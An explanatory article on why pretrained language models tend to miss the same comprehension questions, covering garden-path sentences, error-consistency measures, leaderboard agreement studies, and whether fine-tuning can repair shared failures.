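# Why pretrained language models tend to fail on the same comprehension questions, and whether fine-tuning can fix it

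## What does it mean for two language models to share a comprehension failure?

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each word is to come next in a text or to fill a gap in it. Developers build one by adjusting a large neural network until its estimates fit an enormous collection of writing. The same program can then answer questions, summarize documents and write code. When researchers give several models the same test and compare the answers question by question, they often find that several models get the same questions wrong, sometimes in the same way. The usual repair is to train one of the models a little further on a smaller dataset, but it is not obvious that this can work when every model with a similar background has failed too.

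Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, gave people and 31 language models short sentences, each followed by one question. For example, "The chef hired last month worked overtime" was followed by "Did the chef hire someone?" The right answer is no, because someone else hired the chef. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence: many readers take "hired" for the main verb and have to start again when they reach "worked".

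Test builders call a question and its answer key an item. Answering "yes" to the chef item is a comprehension failure, because the correct answer follows from the text the model was given and requires no outside knowledge. A model that cannot name the capital of Burkina Faso has a gap in its knowledge, which has different remedies.

### How a model comes to answer the question

Training starts with raw text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the developers set the network a prediction task on them, the pretraining objective. Under next-token prediction the network receives "The chef hired last month worked" and must give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The text itself continues with "overtime". Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, describes the training loss as a measure of how "surprised" the model is by the true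 next token. The training procedure changes the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so as to make that surprise smaller. In the notation of van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, training maximizes

L = Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

where uᵢ is the token at position i, k is the number of earlier tokens the network can use, and Θ stands for the parameters. Nobody has to label anything, since the text supplies its own right answers, and so developers can train on trillions of tokens. This stage is pretraining.

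The other common objective is masked-word prediction. Training hides tokens anywhere in a passage, roughly 15% of them in the classic setup, and the network predicts them from the text on both sides, as in "The chef ___ last month worked overtime."

Most current language models use the transformer, a network architecture introduced in 2017 whose central operation is attention. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with every available key, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values as the token's new representation. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key. A model repeats this operation in each of its layers, which number from a dozen to more than a hundred, so its representation of a word like "hired" comes to depend on the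 words around it.

Which words a token can draw on depends on the transformer's layout. In an encoder-only transformer, such as Google's BERT, every token can draw on every other, so the representation of "hired" draws on "worked" from the first layer. Encoders normally train by predicting masked words. In a decoder-only transformer, such as OpenAI's GPT models, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The representation of "hired" therefore draws only on "The chef hired", the same words that mislead a human reader. Later tokens, including those of the question, can still draw on the whole sentence. Decoders train by predicting the next token. An encoder-decoder combines the two layouts. Its encoder processes the input in both directions, and its decoder writes the output token by token. This design was first used for translation.

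The architectures have somewhat different strengths. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (*Seq vs Seq*, 2025) trained pairs of encoders and decoders that differed only in attention direction and training objective. The encoders did better at classification and retrieval, while the decoders did better at generating text. Decoder-only models now dominate, but *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (2025) reports that encoder-decoders of up to about 8 billion parameters matched or beat them on various tasks after instruction tuning of both.

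A decoder that has only been pretrained continues text, so it may follow "Did the chef hire someone?" with another question. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. For a decoder, the loss stays the same and only the data changes, for instance to questions followed by good answers. For an encoder, developers add a small output layer that chooses between fixed labels, here yes and no, and a few thousand labeled examples are typically enough. Pretraining can take months, while fine-tuning for a new task takes minutes to hours, according to van Duijn and colleagues' textbook. That speed is most of fine-tuning's appeal as a repair. The same textbook lists as an open question whether a model's knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, with fine-tuning and the other later stages of training only giving it a usable interface.

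A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, usually accuracy (the share of items a model gets right). A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their benchmark scores. The ranking is of little use for studying shared failures without each model's answers to individual items. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) could use two leaderboards, of 349 and 71 models, because both publish those answers. The questions on both come from a multiple-choice collection that tests broad general knowledge, so a shared error is not necessarily a comprehension failure.

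Saying that a model "missed" an item needs some care, because models usually choose their words by a weighted random draw and may answer differently the next time. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) put simple comprehension questions to seven models, all long since superseded, and repeated each question three times. Falcon, the most consistent, gave the same answer all three times on 83% of items, and Google's Bard did so on 66%. Amouyal and colleagues instead prompted each model eight times in varied ways and averaged the probabilities it gave to the right and wrong answers.

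### Four things "failing alike" can mean

The table gives the answers of four invented models to five invented items, each with options a to d. Wrong answers are in bold.

| Item | Key | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (garden path) | b | **a** | b | **c** | **a** |
| 2 (garden path) | d | d | **a** | d | d |
| 3 (ordinary) | a | a | a | a | a |
| 4 (ordinary) | c | **b** | c | **d** | **b** |
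| 5 (ordinary) | a | a | **c** | a | a |

All four models score three out of five, yet A and B never miss the same question. Similar leaderboard scores are therefore no evidence of a shared failure. On a test of any size, two models with 50% accuracy may miss completely different items, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) note in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*.

Models A and C make errors on the same items, 1 and 4, and this is the basic meaning of a shared failure. The standard measure comes from Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, who wanted to know whether image classifiers and people stumble over the same pictures. They take the share of items on which two observers are both right or both wrong, c_obs, and compare it with the share that their accuracies alone would produce, c_exp. Error consistency is

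κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for complete overlap. The correction matters a great deal for good models. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time and err independently will still agree on 90.5% of items, a case that *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) works out, so raw agreement mostly restates accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues add a caution about what κ can prove. Two systems that work the same way must make similar errors, but similar errors do not establish that they work the same way.

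A and D also give the same wrong answer each time, which is a stronger form of shared failure because different wrong answers can have different causes. If the chef item had four options, the question could be "Who did the hiring?", with the answers "the chef", "the owner", "a customer" and "the sentence does not say". A model that picks "the chef" has probably been misled by the garden path, while a model that picks "the owner" may have analyzed the sentence correctly and then filled in a likely employer. Error consistency counts these two wrong answers as agreement. Because of this limitation, Goel and colleagues designed a measure that treats different wrong answers as disagreement.

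Kim and colleagues use a simpler measure, agreement when both models are wrong. This is the share of items, among those both models miss, on which they choose the same wrong option. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree one third of the time. Observed agreement can be far higher. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The measure is uninformative for yes/no items because they have only one wrong answer, so two models that both miss the original chef question must both have answered "yes".

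Finally, two models can fail on the same type of item without sharing a single error. A and B each miss one of the two garden-path items and one of the three ordinary ones, but they miss different items. Similar scores on one type of item can also reflect a general weakness in one model and a specific one in the other. In the experiment by Amouyal and colleagues, GPT-5 at low reasoning effort scored 46.8% on garden-path sentences and the much smaller Qwen-0.6B scored 45.0%. On the other difficult sentences, GPT-5 scored 93.7% and Qwen-0.6B 51.7%. Qwen-0.6B was close to chance on both types, while GPT-5 had trouble specifically with garden-path sentences, and much less at high reasoning effort. Still, the type of item is what matters to someone trying to fix the failure, because nobody can honestly train a model on the test items, only on similar ones.

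### How often two models fail together

Suppose model 1 is wrong on a share p₁ of the items and model 2 on a share p₂. Mark each item 1 where a model is wrong and 0 where it is right, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the two rows of marks. Then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce. The second is the covariance of the errors, that is, the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the formula to study models that check one another's judgments, but it follows from the definition of correlation and holds for any two test-takers. The error rates also set hard limits:

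max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ P(both wrong) ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The proportion of questions that two models both miss cannot exceed the better model's failure rate. If one model misses 70% of a test and the other misses 60%, they must both miss at least 30% of the questions, regardless of how they were trained.

If two models are each wrong on 20% of items, the product p₁p₂ is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16, so the joint failure rate is 0.04 + 0.16ρ.

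| Error correlation ρ | Both wrong | Other model also wrong, given that one is | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% | 88% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 80% |

Every row describes two models with 80% accuracy, so a leaderboard that prints only scores would show no difference between them. The formula does not account for which wrong answers the models give. In the middle row, if the models chose at random among three wrong options, they would give the same wrong answer on 4% of all items and different wrong answers on 8%.

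When two models have equal error rates, as here, ρ and κ are equal. When the rates differ, neither can reach 1. Suppose one model is wrong on 20% of items and a stronger one on 5%. Even if the weaker model gets wrong every item the stronger one does, ρ is only about 0.46 and κ about 0.35. A low correlation between a strong model and a weak one may therefore hide the fact that the weak model shares all of the strong model's errors. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) warns that κ can never be high between classifiers of very different accuracy. To account for this limit, Gorbett and colleagues also report ρ as a fraction of the largest value the two error rates allow.

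For a larger group, the corresponding measure is the all-wrong rate, the share of items that every model misses. Five independent models, each wrong 20% of the time, would all miss about one item in 3,000. If their errors overlapped completely, they would all miss one in five. These measures don't show why the errors overlap, however. Some items are harder than others or have a faulty answer key, and that alone will produce a positive correlation between the errors of models that have nothing else in common.

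### Two claims to test

The first claim is that similar training produces shared failures. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large pretrained models that others adapt to their own uses, called for research on whether training on similar data might cause uniform failures in the adapted versions. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed a "component-sharing hypothesis," which holds that decision-makers whose systems share training data or underlying models will tend to fail the same people. In its experiments, sharing made outcomes more uniform in some cases, but the hypothesis did not fully explain the pattern. A fair test for language models has to compare pairs with more and less training in common, and separate the effect of that training from the difficulty of the questions.

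The second claim is that fine-tuning on related data is a weak remedy for a shared failure. Related data means training examples for a similar task but from a different distribution than the test, such as questions about news articles when the test consists of garden-path sentences. The reasoning is that if every model with similar pretraining misses the chef item, their common training lacked something, and ordinary question-and-answer data probably lacks it too.

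Even if models share a failure, fine-tuning may still be able to fix it. All the models might miss an item because none had seen its format, in which case a few hundred examples could fix the failure in every model. And a failure found in only one model might remain after any practical amount of fine-tuning. Much depends on what later training does, which the textbook leaves as an open question. If fine-tuning mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, it should fix failures caused by unfamiliar formats but not real gaps in comprehension.

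## Why would similar text and similar objectives produce the same errors?

Pretraining adjusts a model until it predicts text well, and nothing in the process checks whether the model has understood a sentence. The case for expecting models to fail alike starts from that fact and has four steps:

1. Cross-entropy, the loss that developers minimize in pretraining, is lowest when a model's probabilities match those of the text. Models trained on the same text therefore have the same target.
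2. A rare construction adds almost nothing to the average loss, so training does little to correct a model that mishandles it.
3. Cheap cues, such as how common a word is and which words tend to occur together, lower the loss on nearly every sentence. Models therefore pick them up first.
4. Where those cues point to a wrong answer, every model trained this way will miss the item.

The first two steps are mostly arithmetic. The other two are empirical claims, and the last is too strong as it stands.

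### Step 1: the same text sets the same target

If a model gave probability q to the token that actually came next, its loss at that point is −ln q, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A token given probability 0.9 costs 0.11 nats, and one given 0.1 costs 2.30. Averaged over text whose true distribution is p, the loss of a model q splits into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

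H(p) is the unpredictability of the text, which no model can remove. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from q differing from p. It is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose "hired" is the main verb in 95% of the places where "The chef hired" appears in the training text. The lowest-loss model then assigns that reading a probability of 95%, regardless of who trained it or its architecture. Masked-word predictors estimate different probabilities, but the same text determines those too.

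Developers do not all use the same text, but their collections are alike in the frequent words that most affect the loss. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (Kim, 2025) compared a carefully filtered web collection with a rougher one. The 2,500 most frequent words were largely the same in both and made up about three quarters of each.

A shared target doesn't by itself explain comprehension failures, because a model that matched the text perfectly would presumably reinterpret the chef sentence on reaching "worked". But a model that fits its text well still makes some errors, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) attributes to the fitting itself. A model could avoid errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but it would then fit the text very badly.

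In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) studied arbitrary facts, meaning facts that nobody could work out from the rest of the training data. They proved that a calibrated model, roughly one whose probabilities match actual frequencies, must generate false statements at a rate close to the share of these facts that occur exactly once in training. If a fifth of them occur once, the rate is about a fifth. The result holds for any architecture, even when the training data contains no errors.

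So shared training data can give differently built models similar error rates. The theorem does not imply that they will err on the same items, since two models could invent different birthdays for the same person. It also does not extend to garden-path sentences, because Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on systematic matters such as arithmetic, and grammar is more like arithmetic than like birthdays. Comprehension failures therefore have to come mainly from models falling short of the target.

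### Step 2: rare constructions barely register in the loss

Take a construction that occurs once in every 10,000 tokens. At the token where it matters, one model gives the correct continuation a probability of 0.1 and a better model gives it 0.9. The weaker model's extra loss at that token is ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 = ln 9, or about 2.2 nats. Averaged over all tokens, the cost is

0.0001 × ln 9 ≈ 0.00022 nats per token

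The average loss in Kim's main experiments was a little over 3.1 nats. Learning the construction would therefore lower the total by about 0.007%.

Kim's results also show that the average can improve while rare words get worse. Enlarging the vocabulary from 24,000 tokens to 196,000 reduced the overall loss from 3.179 to 3.136 nats, nearly 200 times the gain from learning the construction above. Over the same range, the loss on the 20,000 rarest words rose from 11.2 to 13.4 nats. The 2,500 most frequent words accounted for nearly 75% of the total loss, so a small improvement on them outweighed a large deterioration elsewhere. These models had only 85 million parameters, but models with 450 million behaved the same way. Rare words differ from rare constructions (every word in the chef sentence is common), but the averaging works the same way for both.

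A construction that contributes only a small share of the loss can still appear very often. One that occurs once in 10,000 tokens appears a billion times in a training run of 10 trillion tokens. Each appearance also produces a large correction if the model gets it wrong. The correction to the right token's score is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the probability the model gives that token, so it is nine times as strong when q is 0.1 as when q is 0.9. And once a large model has learned the common patterns, rare ones make up more of the loss it can still reduce. The arithmetic is therefore a reason to expect models to learn rare constructions late, and small models perhaps never, but not a reason to think that a large model cannot learn them.

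### Step 3: when unsure, models lean towards probable text

The fullest statement of the idea that errors follow text probability comes from McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*. Autoregression is another name for next-token prediction. They start from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of an output given an input satisfies

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

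The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the input, and the second measures how common the answer is as a piece of text. In a task with one correct answer, the first factor should be zero for every other answer, so how common those answers are should make no difference. But a model's estimate of fit is rarely that exact, so the second factor can determine which answer the model gives.

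McCoy and colleagues give the example of a coded message that reads, once deciphered, "their names were chanted for security reasons". Suppose a model's reading of the code favors "chanted" over "changed" by nine to one, but "changed" is 50 times as likely in that sentence. The combined odds are then more than five to one for the wrong word. GPT-4 did answer "changed". On a set of such sentences, it and GPT-3.5 produced the familiar version more often than the correct one. Two models could make this kind of error in exactly the same words, because the wrong answer comes from the text they trained on. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that a model literally calculates the two factors, only that it should behave as if it did.

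They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks, most of which a short computer program could do perfectly. One of the tasks uses rot-13, a code that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet and that people use online to hide spoilers. These are some of GPT-4's accuracies:

| Task | Probable or common case | Improbable or rare case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a rot-13 message (probability of the answer) | 51% | 13% |
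| Reverse a list of words (probability of the answer) | 97% | 53% |
| Encode a sentence in rot-13 (probability of the input) | 21% | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin (common or rare variant) | 42% | 23% |

McCoy, Yao and colleagues added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 to the models tested in the 2024 journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. The probability of the correct answer affected accuracy in all but two combinations of model and task, and in one of those Gemini scored zero throughout. How common a task is also affected accuracy. Decoding a shift of 12 letters is no harder than decoding a shift of 13, but a shift of 12 is over 100 times rarer on the internet. GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages at each of the three most common shifts (1, 3 and 13) and under 3% at every other shift. When it failed to decode a message, it sometimes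 produced a famous quotation, in one case "To be or not to be". Claude 3 was better at some of the rare shifts, though its accuracy was also highest at 13.

Models from four companies thus had the same weakness, as the argument predicts. But the results are averages for types of item, so they don't show how often two models missed the same item. Ciphers and word lists also differ from reading comprehension. McCoy and colleagues chose them because they expected language models to have trouble with improbable text, and they claim only that such cases are harder for the models, not impossible.

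Reasoning before answering does not necessarily avoid the problem. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4 decode single words one letter at a time, writing out each step. Its accuracy ranged from 26% for nonsense strings such as "xcbrouw" to 70% for words such as "mariner". Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 followed similar trends. GPT-4 was nearly perfect at the same puzzle with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the reasoning but still made errors on improbable words.

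McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained specifically to reason. Its accuracy on ciphers rose from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The difference between common and rare tasks had almost disappeared on the original tests, but it came back on harder ones, such as sorting a list in which every word began with the same letter. In some cases the difference appeared only in the number of tokens o1 used. It scored 100% on acronyms made from the first letters of words and 99.9% on the rarer kind made from second letters, but the rarer kind took far more tokens.

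All these models are now old, and their scores don't show what current ones can do, but newer models show the same tendency. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested the latest models at the time on probability problems, using familiar wordings and reworded versions with the same structure. The models still behaved differently when the wording no longer resembled their training data.

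### Step 4: items on which the cues mislead

Comprehension tests can use sentences in which grammar and word association point to different answers. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) did this in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, using sentences that nest one clause inside another. In "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail," the waiter delivered the mail, but word association suggests that the mailman did. Other sentences had the same structure but described plausible events, such as a dog chasing a cat. The test had 9,720 questions and up to six levels of nesting.

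Without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 78.8% on questions about what someone did when the sentence was plausible and 51.2% when it was not. On questions about who did it, they averaged 74.6% and 59.5%. Plausibility made little difference to overall accuracy at one or two levels of nesting, but a gap appeared at the third level and widened with further nesting. As Bayes' rule predicts, association hardly mattered while the models could still work out the grammar, but it increasingly determined their answers as their grasp of the grammar weakened. The result reversed on questions about the consequences of someone's involvement, where the models did slightly worse on plausible sentences (14.8% against 20.4%), apparently because they followed a likely chain of events instead of the one described.

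Extended reasoning affected the three differently. At the deepest reasoning level, it reduced Claude's gap on the easiest questions from 38 points to under 3. In Gemini and DeepSeek, it helped more with the plausible sentences than with the implausible ones. More reasoning also reduced GPT-5's trouble with garden-path sentences.

None of this shows that every model misses every misleading item. The three models got about half of the questions about implausible actions right, and Madhusudan and colleagues compared average accuracies, not which questions each model missed. The plausible and implausible sentences also used different nouns and verbs, so plausibility may not explain the whole gap. The fourth step is defensible if it claims only that misleading cues make an item harder for most models with this training, and that models that miss the item will tend to choose the answer the cue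 suggests.

### Shared fine-tuning data and borrowed answers

Models can also acquire the same errors after pretraining. Many developers have fine-tuned on the same public datasets, which contain accidental regularities called annotation artifacts. The best-known cases come from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To build the main datasets, researchers showed paid workers a sentence and asked them to write a new one for each of these three relationships. The workers often wrote contradictions by adding a word like "not" or "nobody".

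Gururangan and colleagues showed the problem in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) by training a simple classifier on the workers' sentences alone, without the sentences they were supposed to follow from or contradict. It still chose the right label 67% of the time on one dataset and 53% on another, where guessing would give about a third. A model fine-tuned on such data can lower its loss by treating "nobody" as a sign of contradiction. It may then label "Nobody was in the restaurant" as contradicting "The restaurant was empty", and any other model fine-tuned on the same examples may make the same error, whatever its pretraining. Test items written in the same way contain the same artifact, so an ordinary test score will not reveal the error. Models also have other problems with negation that do not depend on these datasets.

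Models can also come to share errors more directly, when one is trained on another's answers, which is called distillation. The loss works as before, but the new model now learns to match text from a teacher model, including its mistakes. If the teacher answers "yes" 70% of the time when asked whether the chef hired someone, the new model minimizes its loss on that question by doing the same. Distillation can therefore pass on a particular wrong answer, not just the kind of shared weakness that rare constructions cause. Two models with the same teacher could make very similar errors even if their pretraining text had little in common.

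Model-written text also reaches later models through the web. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James et al., 2025) cites earlier work showing that generated text overuses frequent words and loses rare ones. The effect on any one construction may be modest. If models use it half as often as people do, and a third of the next model's training data is model-written, its frequency drops from 1 in 10,000 tokens to 1 in 12,000. The loss would add up over several generations of models, but copying a teacher's answers seems a much more likely cause of identical errors today.

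### The same target leaves room for different errors

The main objection to the argument is that no model reaches the optimum, and a shared optimum does not determine which errors models make when they fall short of it. Suppose two models are each 0.05 nats per token above the lowest possible loss. Each could be mishandling more than 200 constructions like the one in step 2, at 0.00022 nats each, and the two models need not mishandle any of the same ones. The small effect of rare constructions on the loss therefore counts against the conclusion as well as for it, because minimizing the loss does little to constrain how a model handles them.

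Several results support the objection. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) reports that models with the same pretraining loss, and even the same architecture, performed differently on later tasks. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) describes a task on which a model trained on next-token prediction still had a large cross-entropy over whole sequences, but succeeded when it could make several attempts and keep the best. A developer can therefore infer rather little about what two models can do from their losses alone.

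Algayres and colleagues came closer to testing the point about rare items. They compared eight designs, each trained once on 10 million words and once on 100 million. The models had to prefer a correct sentence, such as "The cat is sleeping on the mat", to one with a wrong word swapped in, such as "The boat is sleeping on the mat." All of them did worse when the swapped words were rare in their training text, as the four-step argument predicts. But on most of the tests, they differed more from one another on rare words than on common ones, even though the designs had trained on the same text.

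In another test, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which cipher shift had produced them. No answer was better than any other, so the guesses reflected the models' default preferences. If similar text gave all models the same preferences, the three should have made similar guesses. Google's two Gemma models favored a few small shifts, and the larger of them strongly preferred a single one, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of 3. Meta's Llama model spread its guesses more widely and leaned towards larger shifts. The result shows that default preferences can vary between developers, but it doesn't rule out an effect of shared text, because the companies' training data and fine-tuning also differ.

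The usual explanation is that developers train similar networks with similar optimization methods, and these methods favor some solutions over others with equal loss, a tendency called implicit bias. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* found that models kept improving on downstream tasks after their pretraining loss had stopped falling, and that larger models did better than smaller ones at the same loss. It attributes these results to implicit bias. If a similar bias leads networks to learn word associations before sentence structure, models that stop short of the optimum will make similar errors. Experiments on learning order can check whether networks do learn in this order. The bias need not determine every error, though, since two training runs of the same model can end with different ones.

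The reply is plausible, but the bias in that experiment favored solutions that transferred *better* to other tasks, which is not evidence that models share mistakes. The reply also changes the original claim, because explaining shared failures now requires similar training procedures as well as similar text and a similar objective. The narrower prediction is that models that miss an item should mostly choose the same wrong answer when a familiar association points to it. Their errors should scatter if nothing in the item favors one wrong answer over the others, unless the models learned from the same teacher or the same flawed dataset.

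## How often do models on public leaderboards fail on the same items?

When two models on a public leaderboard both miss a multiple-choice question, they choose the same wrong option far more often than they would by guessing randomly. There are also a few questions that every model in a large group gets wrong, even when the group includes leading models of mid-2026. But most questions in these studies test knowledge or mathematics, and there is much less evidence about reading.

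### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim and colleagues took their larger dataset from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which the company Hugging Face ran for models that anyone can download. They started with its 500 most accurate models, dropped those without usable records, and kept at most five from any one person who had fine-tuned other developers' models. Their smaller dataset came from HELM, a Stanford University leaderboard that also covers commercial models. For every pair of models, they calculated how often the two gave the same answer when both were wrong.

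| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average agreement when both models are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Agreement if models picked wrong options at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Share of pairs above that random level | 100% | 97.5% |

The random level is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while HELM's have four. Gorbett and colleagues report that a pair of models gave the same wrong answer on 17.7% of all Hugging Face questions and 9.2% of all HELM questions, counting questions that either model answered correctly.

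Random choice is a weak baseline because test writers usually make some wrong options more tempting than others. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 70% of the wrong answers and the other two attract 15% each. Two models that choose independently at these rates will agree on 53.5% of their joint errors (0.7² + 2 × 0.15²), not far below the 60% on HELM. A shared preference for certain answer letters could also increase agreement, although *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) traced most of that effect to one small model among 24.

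Some pairs agreed much more often than average. Two of Meta's Llama models agreed on 97% of their joint errors on HELM, which is unsurprising because Meta built one on a text-only relative of the other. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, agreed on 99.87%. The two models both missed about 3,100 questions, or 22% of the total, and gave different wrong answers to only about four of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. Training on similar web text could hardly produce so close a match. A shared base model, training on the same teacher model's answers, or a mistake in the leaderboard's records seems more likely.

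### Which pairs agree most

Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression, an equation that predicts each pair's agreement from the characteristics of the two models. For the 60,726 Hugging Face pairs, its main terms are

agreement = 0.398 + 0.076 × (same architecture) + 0.066 × (same company) + 0.014a₁ + 0.013a₂ + 0.023a₁a₂

Each bracket equals 1 if the description fits the pair and 0 otherwise. The variables a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies, in standard deviations above or below the average. The full equation also includes the models' size and generation, and it predicts less agreement between models of very different sizes.

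Two models of average accuracy, from different companies and with different architectures, should therefore give the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions they both miss. The prediction rises to 54% if they share both company and architecture. It is also 54% for two unrelated models whose accuracy is two standard deviations above average. On HELM, being from the same company adds only 0.022 to the predicted agreement rate, while raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation adds about 0.135.

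"Architecture" here means a base design such as Llama's, not a broader category such as the transformer. Many models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of other people's pretrained models, so two with the same architecture will often share the same pretraining. The 0.076 therefore can't be attributed to network design alone. The 60,726 pairs also provide less evidence than that many independent pairs would, since each model appears in 348 of them.

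The effect of accuracy also has more than one possible explanation. Strong models may be converging on the same misconceptions. But their errors also fall mostly on hard or faulty questions, where one wrong option may be plausible enough that every model picks it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for differences in how hard the questions are or how close the wrong answers are to the truth.

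### A measure that corrects for chance

Goel and colleagues call their measure of similarity chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA. Like error consistency, CAPA corrects for accuracy. It also distinguishes between different wrong answers and uses the probability a model gives to each option instead of only its top choice. The calculation has three steps.

**1. Observed agreement.** For each item, we multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. For the question "Who did the hiring?" in the chef example, if one model gives the four options probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum is 0.30 + 0.06 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.38. The average of these sums over all items is c_obs.

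**2. Expected agreement.** Let p̄₁ and p̄₂ be the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. Two independent models with these averages, which spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong options, would agree at the rate

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × (average of 1/(n − 1))

where n is the number of options an item has. If both averages are 0.7 and every item has four options, this comes to 0.49 + 0.09 × ⅓ = 0.52.

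**3. Rescaling.** The last step is the same as for error consistency:

κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

With an observed agreement of 0.60, the example gives 0.08/0.48, or about 0.17.

Because CAPA uses probabilities, two identical models can score 0, the value for independent models. This happens if both give "yes" and "no" a probability of 0.5 on every item, because observed and expected agreement are then both 0.5. Models could therefore get a higher CAPA just by becoming more confident. The second step also treats all wrong options as equally likely to be chosen, so CAPA has the same weakness as Kim and colleagues' random baseline.

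Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in its group, so that copies and closely related models would not account for the result. The more accurate groups had higher CAPA on both tests. This trend appeared in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, and in most of the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles.

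The models' growing confidence does not explain this trend. It remained when Goel and colleagues used only each model's top answer, and when they used error consistency, which does not use probabilities. A measure based on the distance between the models' probability distributions showed no clear trend, but it does not correct for accuracy.

The trend was steeper among models fine-tuned to follow instructions. In a comparison of models with similar accuracy, CAPA between Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B was 0.04 for the pretrained-only versions and 0.17 for the instruction-tuned versions. Goel and colleagues suggest that developers may have used similar instruction data, which would fit the idea that models also acquire shared errors after pretraining.

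This work used MMLU-Pro answers from the same leaderboard as Kim and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their result. All the models date from early 2025 or earlier. Goel and colleagues concluded that question difficulty was not a significant factor in the trend, but *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that accounting for difficulty greatly reduced the excess agreement on both leaderboards.

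### Questions that every model gets wrong

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all fail on the same item, which pairwise agreement does not show. The models ranged from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro down to small downloadable ones. One test was MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems with no answer options. All 67 models had answered 330 of the problems, and they all failed on the same 17 (5.2%). The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%, because 17 is a small number.

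Chen repeated the count on other tests, in some cases with fewer models:

| Test | Answer format | Items every model missed | All-wrong rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Free response | 17 of 330 | 5.2% |
| MATH-Hard (harder competition problems) | Free response | 13 of 298 | 4.4% |
| Competitive programming | Working code | 5 of 63 | 7.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | Multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 0% |
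| GPQA-Diamond | Free response | 10 of 79 | 12.7% |

The two GPQA-Diamond rows show that the answer format affects how often all the models fail on the same question. When the 79 free-response questions were asked as multiple choice, at least one model answered each of them correctly. Without the options, average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%, and there were 10 questions that no model answered correctly.

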